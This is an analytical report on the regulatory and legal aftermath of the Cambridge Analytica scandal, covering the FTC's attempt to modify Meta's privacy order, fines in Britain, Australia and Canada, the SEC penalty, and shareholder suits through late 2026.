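Facebook and the FTC blacked out the specific weaknesses before releasing the report. MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* noted that this made it hard for outsiders to judge whether the company was complying. Protiviti plainly looked harder than PwC had, so the redesign let the regulator learn more, but users, investors and journalists could not tell how serious the remaining problems were.

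### The 2023 order to show cause

On 3 May 2023 the FTC voted three to nothing to issue its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. The FTC relied mainly on Protiviti's report, which it had held for nearly two years. It listed weaknesses in areas including risk assessment, product reviews, oversight of outside developers, incident handling, data deletion, security and staff training, but most of the descriptions are redacted. In one unredacted passage, about developers, the FTC noted that the problems lay in the same areas that had led to its 2019 case.

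The FTC concluded it had "reason to believe" Meta had not set up an effective privacy programme. Zuckerberg and other executives were supposed to certify compliance throughout this period, but in the parts of its findings that it published, the FTC accused nobody of signing a false certificate. Either it thought a programme could fall short without making the certificates false, or it had not checked whether they were true.

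It also alleged two specific deceptions. In April 2018, less than four weeks after the Cambridge Analytica stories, Facebook promised that apps would lose access to the private data of anyone who had not used them for 90 days. Some apps kept receiving that data until June 2020, about two months after the new order took effect. The promise was part of Facebook's response to the scandal, so the alleged breach bears directly on whether the scandal changed its conduct.

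The other deception concerned Messenger Kids, a messaging app for children under 13. Facebook told parents that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. But between June 2018 and July 2019, the Android version did not check whether everyone in a group chat had approval to talk to everyone else. Separate coding errors let users of the ordinary Messenger app add unapproved people to children's video calls from November 2018 to January 2019 and again from May to July 2019. The FTC alleged that these misrepresentations broke the 2012 order and the children's privacy law.

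The proposed changes went well beyond these faults. They included:

- a ban on making money from the data of users under 18, even after they turned 18, whether through advertising or by improving Meta's own models and algorithms;
- a halt to all new or changed products until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps;
- a duty to bring companies that Meta bought under the order;
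- a duty to report its own breaches of its privacy commitments;
- tighter limits on facial recognition.

Under the ban, Meta could still use minors' data to run its services and keep them secure. The ban is only loosely connected to the alleged breaches, because the Messenger Kids errors affected who could talk to children and had nothing to do with advertising. The FTC's case for the ban therefore depends largely on the argument that a company that has broken earlier promises needs stricter limits.

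The halt on new products would matter even more to a company that changes its apps constantly. The proposal would require an outside assessor's approval before any launch, which makes it a true advance rule. Chopra had complained that the 2020 order left that decision to the company. Had the proposal applied in July 2021, Protiviti's findings would probably have stopped every launch. It would also have put great pressure on the assessor, whose client would have lost money every day the assessor withheld approval.

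The FTC did not ask for money. A civil penalty would have required a court case, as in 2019. The 2019 settlement had also released Facebook from claims that it violated the 2012 order through nearly all the Messenger Kids errors and more than half of the period in which apps wrongly kept their access. The FTC could still cite that conduct as a reason for new rules, but could not collect a fine for it in this proceeding.

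### Meta's reply

Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023), published the same day, called the action "a political stunt". The company denied breaking the order and complained that it had had no chance to respond beforehand. It argued that the FTC was relying on events Meta had disclosed years earlier and on an assessment of the first six months of a 20-year agreement, and said another assessor's report was due shortly.

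The point about timing is partly persuasive. A new programme is likely to have gaps after six months, and Facebook had predicted this in its compliance report. If the gaps were dangerous in July 2021, it is hard to see why the FTC waited until May 2023 to act, just before it could have checked whether Meta had closed them. But Facebook had agreed to have the programme working within 180 days, and the order gave it no extra time.

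Meta had 30 days to answer formally, but it obtained several extensions and answered on 1 April 2024, eleven months after the FTC acted. Meta (2024) maintained that it had dealt with all of the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment had endorsed the programme's design and growth. If so, the FTC's strongest evidence was out of date. But that part of the public filing is almost entirely blacked out, and the FTC has not yet ruled on the facts.

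### Who may change the order

Nearly all the litigation since 2023 has been about whether the FTC can change the order, and no court has decided whether Meta violated it. The dispute arose because the 2019 settlement put the privacy terms in an attachment to the court order that Judge Kelly signed, and the FTC then issued the same terms as its own order. Meta argues that the attachment is part of the court's order, so only the judge can change it. The FTC argues that the terms are its own order, which the FTC Act allows it to revise when circumstances change or the public interest requires it.

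Kelly at first sided with the FTC. In November 2023 he ruled that he had ordered Facebook to consent to the new terms but had never ordered it to comply with them, so he had no jurisdiction over changes to them. Two days later Meta filed a second suit, arguing that the FTC's procedure violated the Constitution, including the rights to due process and a jury trial. In March 2024 Judge Randolph Moss refused to halt the proceeding, finding that Meta was unlikely to win on any of its constitutional claims and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. On 29 March an appeals court refused an emergency injunction and found that none of the claims was likely to succeed "given binding precedent and the unusual record".

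Moss did not dismiss the suit because the Supreme Court was about to decide *SEC v. Jarkesy*, a case about agencies' in-house hearings. In June 2024 the Court ruled that the SEC must go before a jury when it seeks fines for fraud. That August the FTC, which was not seeking fines from Meta, again asked Moss to dismiss the suit.

On 10 January 2025, the FTC ruled in its *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that it could change a consent order without the company's agreement. Meta's main argument was that a consent order exists only because the company consented, so the agency cannot rewrite it alone, just as one party cannot rewrite a contract. The commissioners answered that consent orders are orders under the FTC Act like any others, and that otherwise the agency would have no authority to accept settlements. They also pointed to the agreement Facebook signed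 in 2011, which let the FTC change the resulting order in the same way as its other orders. Meta replied that the 2020 order contained no such clause, but the commissioners held that the 2011 agreement was still in force.

The strongest part of the FTC's case is that Facebook agreed to that clause. But the agency was judging its own authority, and a court may disagree. There is also little recent practice to go by. When Meta objected that the FTC had never reopened a consent order against a company's wishes, the commissioners cited contested cases from the 1960s and 1970s.

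Meta also argued that the FTC was unlawfully enforcing its own order, which only a court may do. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, joined the other commissioners in rejecting this argument but disliked the Commission's reasoning. In *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) wrote that enforcement means compelling a company to obey, through an injunction or a penalty. Changing an order compels nobody to obey it, and he thought the FTC had caused the confusion by using the word "enforcement" loosely. His position mattered because he became chairman later in the month he issued the statement, when the administration changed, and the government has continued to defend the proceeding.

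In May 2025 the appeals court reversed Kelly's 2023 decision that he lacked jurisdiction over the settlement and told him to consider Meta's arguments, as MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reported. The court did not decide whether the FTC could change the terms. Meta asked Kelly again to stop the FTC, and in April 2026 the government opposed the request, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The government argued that when Meta settled in 2020, it knew the law let the FTC modify its own orders and let Meta appeal afterwards.

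At a hearing on 12 November 2026, Meta's lawyer argued that the court had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. No ruling had appeared by 5 December 2026.

The proposal has therefore been pending for three years and seven months, more than twice as long as the FTC took to investigate Facebook and settle with it in 2018 and 2019. If Kelly rules for the FTC, the agency must still resolve the disputed facts, possibly after a hearing, and decide whether to adopt the changes. Meta could then appeal to a federal appeals court. Meanwhile the 2020 order stays in force, but Meta can keep making money from teenagers' data in ways the proposal would forbid, and anyone who was 14 and a half when the FTC made the proposal is now an adult.

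### TikTok's attempt to end its order

An order can also end early if the government agrees to give it up. In February 2019 the FTC reached a $5.7 million settlement with Musical.ly, an app that ByteDance had bought and folded into TikTok, over its collection of young children's data without their parents' consent. *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also had to obey the children's privacy law, take down videos made by users under 13, and either destroy the data it had wrongly collected or get parents' consent for it. Some of its reporting and record-keeping duties run until 2029.

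The Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance under the same law in 2024. In August 2026 the companies agreed to settle for $400 million, but they would pay $100 million of that only if a court ended the 2019 order (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*). The government supported ending the order, arguing that TikTok's ownership, management and privacy practices had changed. In January 2026, ByteDance had agreed to set up a majority American-owned joint venture for the US service.

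Judge George Wu, in Los Angeles, wrote in a tentative ruling on the FTC's settlement with TikTok that without more detail the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy". On 21 September he refused to approve the settlement, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reported. He would not end the TikTok consent decree merely because the Justice Department had asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*.

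TikTok was willing to pay about 17 times the original penalty to escape an order with roughly three years left, so the order was evidently a real burden or legal risk. Even with the order in place, the government sued TikTok again under the same law within about five years. The government did not insist on keeping the order, which survived because a judge had to approve ending it.

Changing Facebook's order may not require a judge's approval. The FTC Act allows the agency to "alter, modify, or set aside" its own orders, a power that Meta is fighting. If the FTC wins, a later and friendlier Commission could loosen the privacy terms on its own. If Meta wins its argument that the terms belong to the court, the FTC will find it harder to tighten them, but Meta will also need a judge's permission to get out of them.

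## The fines in Britain, Australia and Canada

Kogan's app also collected data on people outside the United States. Regulators in Britain, Australia and Canada accused Facebook of breaking their privacy laws, but together they have obtained less than 1 per cent of the money the FTC did. Britain's regulator could fine Facebook directly, but only up to a low legal maximum. The Australian and Canadian regulators had to take the company to court, and their cases took years.

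| Country | People who used the app | People whose data it may have reached | Could the regulator fine Facebook itself? | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1,040 to 1,765 | About 1 million | Yes, up to £500,000 | £500,000, paid in November 2019 |
| Australia | 53 | About 311,000 | No, it had to ask a court | A$50 million compensation fund, agreed in December 2024 |
| Canada | 272 | More than 600,000 | No, and a court could not fine it either | No money; Supreme Court ruling pending |

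### Britain's maximum fine

In July 2018 the ICO told Facebook that it intended to fine the company £500,000, the maximum under the Data Protection Act 1998. It imposed the fine on 24 October, after considering Facebook's objections. According to National Technology, this single fine covered conduct from 2007 to 2014.

The ICO found that Facebook had breached two of the Act's principles. The first required companies to process personal data fairly, and Facebook had let the app collect data on its users' friends without telling them. The seventh required suitable measures against unauthorised use of data. Kogan had promised Facebook that the app was only for research. Bird & Bird, a law firm that analysed the penalty notice, reported that Facebook never checked whether he kept that promise and had no system for doing so, such as periodic audits of apps. Facebook's rules against selling data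 did not help its defence, because they made Kogan's use of the data unauthorised and Facebook had done too little to enforce them.

Facebook had also missed a warning sign. On 6 May 2014 Kogan asked to keep his access to user data after the cut-off in May 2015, saying he needed it for research. The ICO (2020) told Parliament that Facebook refused because the request broke its terms, but let the app keep collecting data for the rest of the one-year grace period. Four weeks after the request, Kogan's company signed its contract with Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate.

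Britain's fine against Facebook was worth about $663,000 in the summer of 2018. Facebook's revenue that year was $55.8 billion, so it took in the equivalent of the fine in a little over six minutes. TechRadar's *Facebook slapped with six-figure fine in UK over Cambridge Analytica breach* put the time at seven minutes, based on first-quarter revenue. The Information Commissioner's Office wrote in its notice that a higher penalty would have been "reasonable and proportionate" if the law had allowed one.

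The later limit of 4 per cent of worldwide turnover would have allowed a fine of up to about $2.2 billion (£1.7 billion) based on Facebook's 2018 revenue, some 3,400 times the actual fine. Even that maximum, which a regulator need not impose, is only two weeks' revenue and less than half the FTC's penalty.

The ICO might not have been able to use the higher limit anyway. The new rules came from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Under that regulation, cases that span several countries are led by the regulator in the country where the company has its main European base. Facebook's was in Ireland, and Bird & Bird pointed out that the Irish regulator would have handled such a case while Britain belonged to the EU.

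A cap limits F in the deterrence condition, regardless of the other values. Even if Facebook had been certain in 2014 that the ICO would catch it and fine it immediately, the fine could not have deterred conduct worth more than £500,000 to the company. The cap also narrowed the gap between fines for large and small offenders. In the same investigation, the ICO fined Emma's Diary, a pregnancy and parenting club, £140,000, more than a quarter of the most it could fine Facebook.

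### The appeal and the settlement

Facebook appealed on 21 November 2018, although the fine was a trivial sum for the company. Research Live's *Facebook to appeal against £500,000 ICO fine* reports its argument that the ICO had found no evidence that Kogan shared British users' data with Cambridge Analytica, so the core of the case "no longer relates to the events involving Cambridge Analytica". Facebook also said the decision had implications "far beyond just Facebook".

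The ICO had anticipated the first point in its notice. It reasoned that Facebook had exposed British users to a serious risk that others would use their data for political campaigns, "even if that risk did not eventuate". It also noted that some of the Americans in Kogan's files would have used Facebook while visiting Britain. The first argument is stronger, because the principle concerned Facebook's precautions, regardless of where the data ended up.

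In June 2019 the tribunal hearing Facebook's appeal held that it should consider the company's allegations of bias and unfair procedure by the ICO, and that the ICO should disclose documents about how it had decided on the fine. The ICO appealed that ruling in September. On 30 October the ICO (2019) announced that both sides had withdrawn their appeals. Facebook agreed to pay the full £500,000 without admitting liability, and each side bore its own legal costs. Facebook could keep the documents the ICO had disclosed and use them in its own investigation of Cambridge Analytica, parts of which it had paused at the ICO's direction.

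Facebook paid on 4 November 2019, about 20 months after the scandal broke and before the FTC's penalty was due. Settling saved Facebook no money, but it avoided a tribunal ruling on how far a platform is responsible for its developers. Facebook had said it appealed over this question of principle, so the settlement probably gave it much of what it wanted. The ICO also avoided a hearing about bias.

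### What the ICO found in 2020

Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, closed the investigation on 2 October 2020 in a letter to a parliamentary committee. By then her staff had reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, 700 terabytes of data and more than 300,000 documents.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that Cambridge Analytica's methods were fairly ordinary. The company built its models mostly with free, widely used software, and the models were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used to build them. Some of its staff doubted its leaders' public claims. It had advertised having 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was probably an exaggeration.

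Investigators looking into Cambridge Analytica found data that seemed to come from Kogan in private Gmail accounts and on various servers, and evidence that it had been shared with two universities and another company. Cambridge Analytica's staff had deleted some data in 2016 and more around April 2017, when Nix signed the certificate for Facebook, but were unsure how well the deletion had worked. In its last months, the company drew up plans to move its data abroad, out of the ICO's reach.

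The ICO concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in the 2016 referendum, because the files he supplied covered registered American voters. Cambridge Analytica had done a little work on membership data from the UK Independence Party, but the ICO found no further involvement in the referendum. It also found no additional evidence on the company's servers of Russian involvement. Reports of possible access from Russia fell outside Denham's powers, so she had referred them to the National Crime Agency.

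Some politicians and newspapers treated the letter as proof that nothing had been wrong. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) fairly objected that the letter was limited in scope and replied to particular questions from the committee. Denham found no further breaches by the referendum campaigns serious enough for formal action, but she had already fined two pro-Leave groups, Vote Leave and Leave.EU, a total of £55,000. Some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged, and several senior figures refused to be interviewed.

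Cambridge Analytica probably gathered the data for targeted political advertising, but the ICO could not determine whether any particular American campaign had used Kogan's files. If the ICO had needed to prove how much harm the data did, it would probably have had no case against Facebook. It could fine the company because the law punished poor safeguards whether or not they led to harm.

### Australia: four years before mediation

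The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) could not impose a fine itself, so it sued Facebook in March 2020, in its first civil penalty case. It alleged that Facebook had breached the Privacy Act by disclosing Australians' information to Kogan's app, and had exposed those people to the risk of political profiling.

Nobody knew how large a penalty the court could impose. At the time of the conduct, the Act allowed up to A$1.7 million for each serious or repeated interference with privacy. The limit would have been A$1.7 million if the court had counted a single breach, and about A$529 billion if it had counted one for each of the 311,127 Australians concerned. The FTC's maximum of $38 trillion depended on the same sort of counting.

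The court never decided the question. Facebook argued that it did not operate in Australia, and nearly four years passed before court-ordered mediation began in February 2024. On 17 December 2024 the OAIC accepted an enforceable undertaking, a promise that the regulator can ask a court to enforce, and dropped the case. Meta admitted no wrongdoing, according to Information Age's *Aussie Facebook users score $50m fund*. Rountree, Brown and Orazio wrote in *Meta's $50M settlement with the OAIC fails to clarify the Privacy Act* that important parts of the law remained unresolved.

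The OAIC's *Landmark settlement of $50m from Meta for Australian users* announced a payment programme in which Meta promised up to A$50 million for affected users. Unlike a fine, the programme pays users, though Brookes reported in *Meta to pay $50m over Cambridge Analytica data harvesting* that the government will receive anything left over. The accounting firm KPMG runs the programme, and Meta pays for that separately. Both app users and their friends could apply if they had spent more than 30 days in Australia between November 2013 and December 2015. An equal split among everyone eligible would be about A$161 each, but payments depend on the type of harm each person suffered and the number of applicants.

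The A$50 million was some 50 times the British fine, for about a third as many people. It was worth roughly US$32 million, which Meta took in every two hours or less at its 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The payment came about ten years after Kogan collected most of the data. At the 10 per cent discount rate used earlier, A$50 million due in 2024 had a present value of about A$19 million in 2014.

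Registration closed on 31 December 2025. Particle News' *Australians Invited to Claim Share of A$50 Million Meta Payout* reported that payments should begin from August 2026, but by early December there was no public confirmation that they had begun.

### Canada: eight years and no fine

Canada's privacy commissioner had even less power. The office can investigate a company and recommend changes, but under the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act it needs a court to make them binding. After an investigation that began with a complaint in 2018, the federal commissioner and the commissioner for British Columbia concluded that Facebook had not obtained meaningful consent from app users or their friends and had not adequately protected their information. Facebook disputed the findings. In early 2020 the federal commissioner, Daniel Therrien, asked the Federal Court to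 declare that the company had broken the law, according to CJME, a Saskatchewan radio station.

Therrien then had to prove the case again before a judge. Justice Michael Manson dismissed it in 2023, citing an "evidentiary vacuum", according to an analysis published by Mondaq. The commissioner had not used the office's power to compel evidence from Facebook and had called no expert to explain what the company could have done differently. Manson also accepted Facebook's argument that its duty to protect data ended once a user authorised it to pass the data to an app.

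The Federal Court of Appeal reversed this on 9 September 2024, finding that Facebook had broken the law on both consent and safeguards. Facebook's terms of service ran to about 4,500 words and its data policy to another 9,100. The judges compared the privacy policy's length to an Alice Munro short story, according to National Magazine's *A strong signal to social media giants*. But Facebook had already shut off apps' access to friends' data in 2015, so a court order to correct the practices in the case could have changed little.

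Even that order had no effect, because the appeal court suspended it while Facebook asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear the case. The Supreme Court agreed in June 2025 and heard the appeal on 19 March 2026, according to its docket for *Facebook Inc. v. Privacy Commissioner of Canada*. The judges must decide what counts as meaningful consent and how closely a company must monitor outsiders it gives data to. *Canadian privacy commissioner claims against Facebook reach nation's top court* (Swift, 2026) described Facebook's lawyer as often on the defensive. The court had published no judgment by 5 December 2026, nearly seven years after Therrien sued.

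Facebook faces no fine if it loses the Canadian case. But the British and Australian cases ended in settlements, so this may be the only one of the three to produce a final ruling on what a platform owes the people whose data it gives to developers. Such a ruling would also bind other companies in Canada, and could affect their behaviour more than the British fine did.

Canada's privacy commissioner still depends on companies' agreement. In 2026 the commissioner went back to the Federal Court because Google had refused a recommendation to remove certain search results, according to Global News' *Privacy watchdog takes Google to court over ‘right to be forgotten’ case*. In a separate matter about hacked and disabled accounts, Meta promised the commissioner only "reasonable efforts" to keep its commitments, in a letter published on 3 December 2026.

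Bill C-36, which the Canadian government introduced on 15 June 2026, would allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5 per cent of a company's global revenue. Five per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue was about US$2.8 billion. But Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) cites an estimate by the law professor Michael Geist that the law will not take effect until about 2030, some twelve years after the scandal. A new digital regulator, rather than the privacy commissioner, would enforce it.

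## The SEC fine and the shareholder suits

Facebook's shareholders bore the cost of the privacy regulators' fines. They also had their own complaint against the company, which did not tell them for more than two years that a developer had sold its users' data. The SEC brought a case over that silence in July 2019, and shareholders sued both the company and the people who ran it.

### A risk that had already happened

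Facebook had to list the main risks to its business in its annual and quarterly reports, including the risk that outside developers might misuse personal data. On 28 January 2016, about six weeks after Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed the transfer, Facebook filed an annual report warning that its users' data "may be improperly accessed, used, or disclosed". It gave similar warnings in two more annual reports and six quarterly ones.

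The SEC objected to the word "may" in Facebook's warnings about data misuse. Each warning was literally true, but investors would have concluded from it that no serious misuse had yet occurred. The agency alleged that Facebook "knew, or should have known" that its reports were misleading, so it did not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive.

Facebook had no procedure for getting this kind of news to the people who wrote its reports. Managers met every quarter to identify matters that the company might need to disclose. Several employees who knew about Kogan's sale attended these meetings, but nobody raised it. The staff who monitored developers never saw the draft warnings about developers. Facebook also did not tell its auditors or outside lawyers about the sale. The SEC made this lack of controls a separate charge.

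Some employees had further reasons to worry. Members of the political advertising team had called Cambridge Analytica a "sketchy (to say the least)" firm. In late 2016 some of them knew the firm was naming its Facebook and Instagram advertising audiences after personality traits, which suggested it might still be using Kogan's scores. When reporters asked about Cambridge Analytica in February 2017, Facebook's press staff referred them to the firm's public claim that it "does not use data from Facebook".

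Facebook paid $100 million and accepted an injunction against breaking the same rules again, without admitting or denying the charges. Stretch, its general counsel, said the company had "updated its disclosures and controls accordingly", according to ETCentric's *SEC Fines Facebook $100 Million Over Misuse of User Data*.

The penalty equaled less than 16 hours of Facebook's 2018 revenue. It was still more than three times the only cash gain the SEC identified, about $29 million that employees paid the company to exercise their stock options. But Facebook probably gained much more by delaying the scandal, and the fall in its share price, by two years.

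### What Zuckerberg told the SEC

The SEC charged only the company, although SEC lawyers had questioned Zuckerberg under oath on 19 February 2019, which the FTC never did. The public first saw the transcript in 2022, after an adviser to a campaign group filed a records request. According to the Real Facebook Oversight Board's *RFOB Gains Access To Latest Zuckerberg SEC Transcripts in Cambridge Analytica Case*, the SEC later removed redactions from 114 of the 203 pages.

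Zuckerberg told the SEC that in January 2017 he had emailed colleagues asking them to assess Cambridge Analytica's claims about its influence on elections. Engadget's *SEC deposition shows Zuckerberg misled Congress about Cambridge Analytica timeline* contrasted this with his October 2019 testimony to a House committee that he first learned of the firm around March 2018. He told the committee he was unsure of the exact time, but he had sent the email more than a year before March 2018 and had told the SEC about it eight months before he spoke to the committee.

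In September 2017 he also planned to name the firm in a public statement about election interference. Mezha.Media, a Ukrainian technology site, quotes a draft saying that Facebook was looking into "organizations such as Cambridge Analytica". He left the name out. He explained that colleagues had advised him against naming organisations, according to Reuters' *Facebook held back on naming Cambridge Analytica in 2017* (2022). Redactions hid his reason for wanting to name the firm.

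None of this proves that Zuckerberg knew about Kogan's sale. He could have heard of a boastful political consultancy without knowing where it got its data. According to CNN, his staff had chances to brief him on the leak before 2018 but did not. Meta declined to comment on the transcript except to say that it had settled with the SEC years earlier.

If the staff did keep the news from him, that protected him legally. A company can be liable because its employees collectively knew something and failed to pass it on, but an individual is usually liable for deception only if they knew the truth or had good reason to suspect it.

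### The investors' class action

In a class action in California, people who bought Facebook shares between 3 February 2017 and 25 July 2018 have made much the same argument as the SEC. They sued Facebook, Zuckerberg, then-chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg and then-chief financial officer David Wehner. Because they sued for securities fraud, they must also prove that the defendants meant to deceive investors or were deliberately reckless, and that the deception caused their losses.

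The investors also cite Facebook's promises about users' control of their data. Zuckerberg told the Senate in April 2018 that "every person gets to control who gets to see their content". They say Facebook was still overriding users' settings at the time to share data with favoured companies, including Amazon and Samsung.

Judge Edward Davila dismissed the case three times between September 2019 and December 2021. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived most of it in October 2023. The court held that, on the facts the investors alleged, Facebook's warnings about a possible misuse of data directly contradicted what the company knew. It agreed with Davila that the investors could not sue over Facebook's statement to reporters that its investigation had found no sign of wrongdoing, because the investors had not alleged enough to show that Facebook intended to deceive. The SEC had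 been able to use the same statement because it did not have to prove intent.

Facebook appealed to the US Supreme Court, arguing that a warning about the future makes no claim about the past. The justices heard the appeal, then dismissed it without giving a reason on 22 November 2024 as "improvidently granted", meaning they should not have taken it. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, thought the likely cause was uncertainty about what Facebook had known. The appeals court's decision therefore still binds federal courts in the western states that court covers. It also supports the theory behind the SEC's settlement, a theory Facebook had never contested in court.

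Back in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Facebook argued that its executives had no reason to think their silence would mislead anybody, because the Guardian had reported the data sale in 2015. It added that nobody would try to deceive the public through warnings "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Davila rejected both arguments in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026). He reasoned that most of the articles Facebook cited mentioned the data only in passing, that Facebook or Cambridge Analytica denied any connection in some of them, and that SEC filings exist to inform investors.

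To make its first argument, that investors already knew, Facebook also has to explain why its shares fell so sharply in March 2018. It could answer that some of the information was new, including the evidence that Cambridge Analytica had kept the data.

Davila found the explanation that the executives were protecting users' trust, and therefore advertising revenue, at least as plausible as the explanation that the matter had not occurred to them. He accepted as credible the investors' allegation, based on messages between employees, that Zuckerberg and Sandberg knew Cambridge Analytica held more than 40 million profiles. That conflicts with the account in which staff never briefed Zuckerberg. No trial has yet tested either version, and at this stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true.

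The ruling also stops the investors from arguing that Facebook hid the fact that Cambridge Analytica kept using the data after claiming to have deleted it, because they did not press that point on appeal. They can still pursue the three executives personally, partly over their share sales. They allege that during the period Zuckerberg sold more than $5.2 billion of Facebook shares, Sandberg $389 million and Wehner $21 million. Davila did not rely on these sales in finding that the investors had adequately alleged an intent to deceive.

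In August 2026 the investors asked Davila to certify the class, which would let them sue on behalf of everyone who bought shares in that period, according to MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026). No decision on the request was public by early December, and after more than eight years the court has not decided whether anybody committed fraud.

The investors' suit could cost Facebook much more than the SEC's fine. Their law firm, BLB&G, puts the fall in Facebook's market value at about $100 billion in March 2018 and another $100 billion in July (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*). The July fall followed disappointing results, so Facebook can argue that that drop had other causes. Even 1 per cent of the two falls would be $2 billion, 20 times what the SEC collected. But any payment would come from Facebook's present shareholders,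 some of whom also belong to the class.

Share-price falls of this size may not deter misconduct better than fines do. Like a large fine, they give executives a reason to keep a problem quiet, and a $100 million penalty for silence does little to change that.

### The Delaware suit against the directors

A derivative suit avoids some of these problems because the people who ran the company are supposed to pay, and any money recovered goes to the company. Karen Sbriglio, a shareholder, filed one against Facebook's leaders on 25 April 2018, less than six weeks after the scandal broke. Pension funds, including the California State Teachers' Retirement System, later took the lead. The case went to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which has no juries and hears many of the country's major corporate disputes.

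The eleven final defendants included Zuckerberg, Sandberg and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. The shareholders made three claims:

- The defendants had failed to make Facebook obey the FTC's 2012 order.
- The directors had agreed to pay the FTC $5 billion in 2019, more than necessary, to spare Zuckerberg personal liability.
- Zuckerberg had sold shares while he had inside information.

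Lawyers call the first of these a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware ruling. It is hard to win because shareholders have to show bad faith, not just careless supervision. They could show, for example, that directors knew of clear warnings and chose to ignore them.

In the second claim, the shareholders argued that $5 billion was too much, whereas the usual criticism of the FTC settlement, which Chopra shared, was that it was too little. Both could be right that the FTC's release of claims against executives was valuable to Zuckerberg. The shareholders' best evidence may have been Facebook's own statement to a court that the penalty was far more than the FTC could reasonably have won at trial. But a company can have honest reasons to overpay, such as ending an investigation quickly, and the shareholders would have had to show how much less the FTC would have accepted without protection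 for Zuckerberg.

According to DLA Piper's *Settlement reached in Meta investors suit over privacy violations* (2025), the shareholders sought $8 billion to cover the FTC penalty and other fines and legal costs. If they had won it all, the defendants who ran Facebook, rather than the company itself, would have paid for its privacy violations.

The shareholders gathered far more evidence than most private plaintiffs do. Delaware lets shareholders inspect some company records before suing, and in 2019 several of them won a trial over that right and obtained 33,888 pages. In May 2023 the court refused to dismiss their main claims. By the time the main case went to trial, they had more than 1.7 million documents, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement, Compromise, and Release* (2025). Their lawyers questioned Zuckerberg under oath, along with witnesses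 from PwC and Protiviti, the firms that had assessed Facebook's privacy programme.

Sandberg had used a personal email account under a pseudonym and erased messages that were probably relevant to the case. In January 2025 the court sanctioned her by requiring stronger evidence than usual for her defences at trial and ordering her to pay some of the shareholders' legal expenses. The sanction had little effect because the trial lasted only one day.

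### Who paid the $190 million

The trial opened on 16 July 2025, after four failed attempts at mediation. It was the first time a Caremark claim had reached trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta Investors Settle Suit With Zuckerberg, Other Officials* (2025) reported testimony on the first day that there "wasn't any indication" that Zuckerberg had been personally involved in wrongdoing. The next morning the parties accepted a proposal from the mediator, so Zuckerberg did not have to testify.

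They disclosed the settlement amount, $190 million, in November. Zuckerberg and the other leaders formally agreed to pay the company this sum, as Tom Hals reported for Reuters, but insurers provided the money, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026). No public document shows that any defendant contributed.

Meta received what was left of the settlement after legal fees and expenses, and the shareholders received nothing directly. Verus' *$190M Meta Settlement Signals New Era of Board Accountability in Data Privacy* puts the fees at about $53.6 million and the expenses at $4.4 million, which would leave the company about $132 million, or seven hours of its 2024 revenue.

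| Case | Who was accused | Who paid | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC, settled July 2019 | Facebook only | Facebook, $100 million | The SEC |
| Investors' class action, pending | Facebook, Zuckerberg, Sandberg and Wehner | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| Delaware suit, settled July 2025 | Eleven current and former directors and executives | Insurers, $190 million | Meta, after legal costs |

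Meta also agreed to change some of its rules. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Notice of Pendency of the Action, Proposed Settlement of the Action* (2025), employees can report suspected privacy violations anonymously, and a board committee will get a quarterly summary of identified privacy problems. The chief legal officer or a deputy must approve executives' plans for selling shares. Zuckerberg no longer decides whether other directors have conflicts of interest. These changes are modest, though the last one limits Zuckerberg's own power.

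The court approved the settlement on 7 April 2026, about eight years after Sbriglio sued. The defendants denied all wrongdoing, maintaining that they had overseen Facebook properly and approved the FTC settlement lawfully. They said they were settling only to avoid the cost and distraction of more litigation.

The shareholders had good reasons to settle too. They faced an uncertain verdict, likely appeals and a legal standard under which no plaintiff had yet won at trial. The $190 million settlement was about 2.4 per cent of the $8 billion they had sought. Accepting it made financial sense if they expected a trial to bring in less than the settlement on average, allowing for the chance of winning nothing. They may have been too cautious, but they had seen the evidence, and the public has seen only part of it.

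### Why it is hard to make directors pay

Delaware generally does not allow a company to reimburse directors for what they pay to settle a derivative suit, but it does allow the company to buy insurance that covers those payments, and companies usually do. Shareholders can therefore end up paying the premiums for insurance that protects directors from the shareholders' own suit.

These policies typically exclude deliberate fraud, but often only after a court has made a final finding of fraud. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle before a verdict, since the defendants keep their coverage and the plaintiffs can collect from an insurer without pursuing individuals. Such a settlement also means the court never rules on whether the directors did anything wrong.

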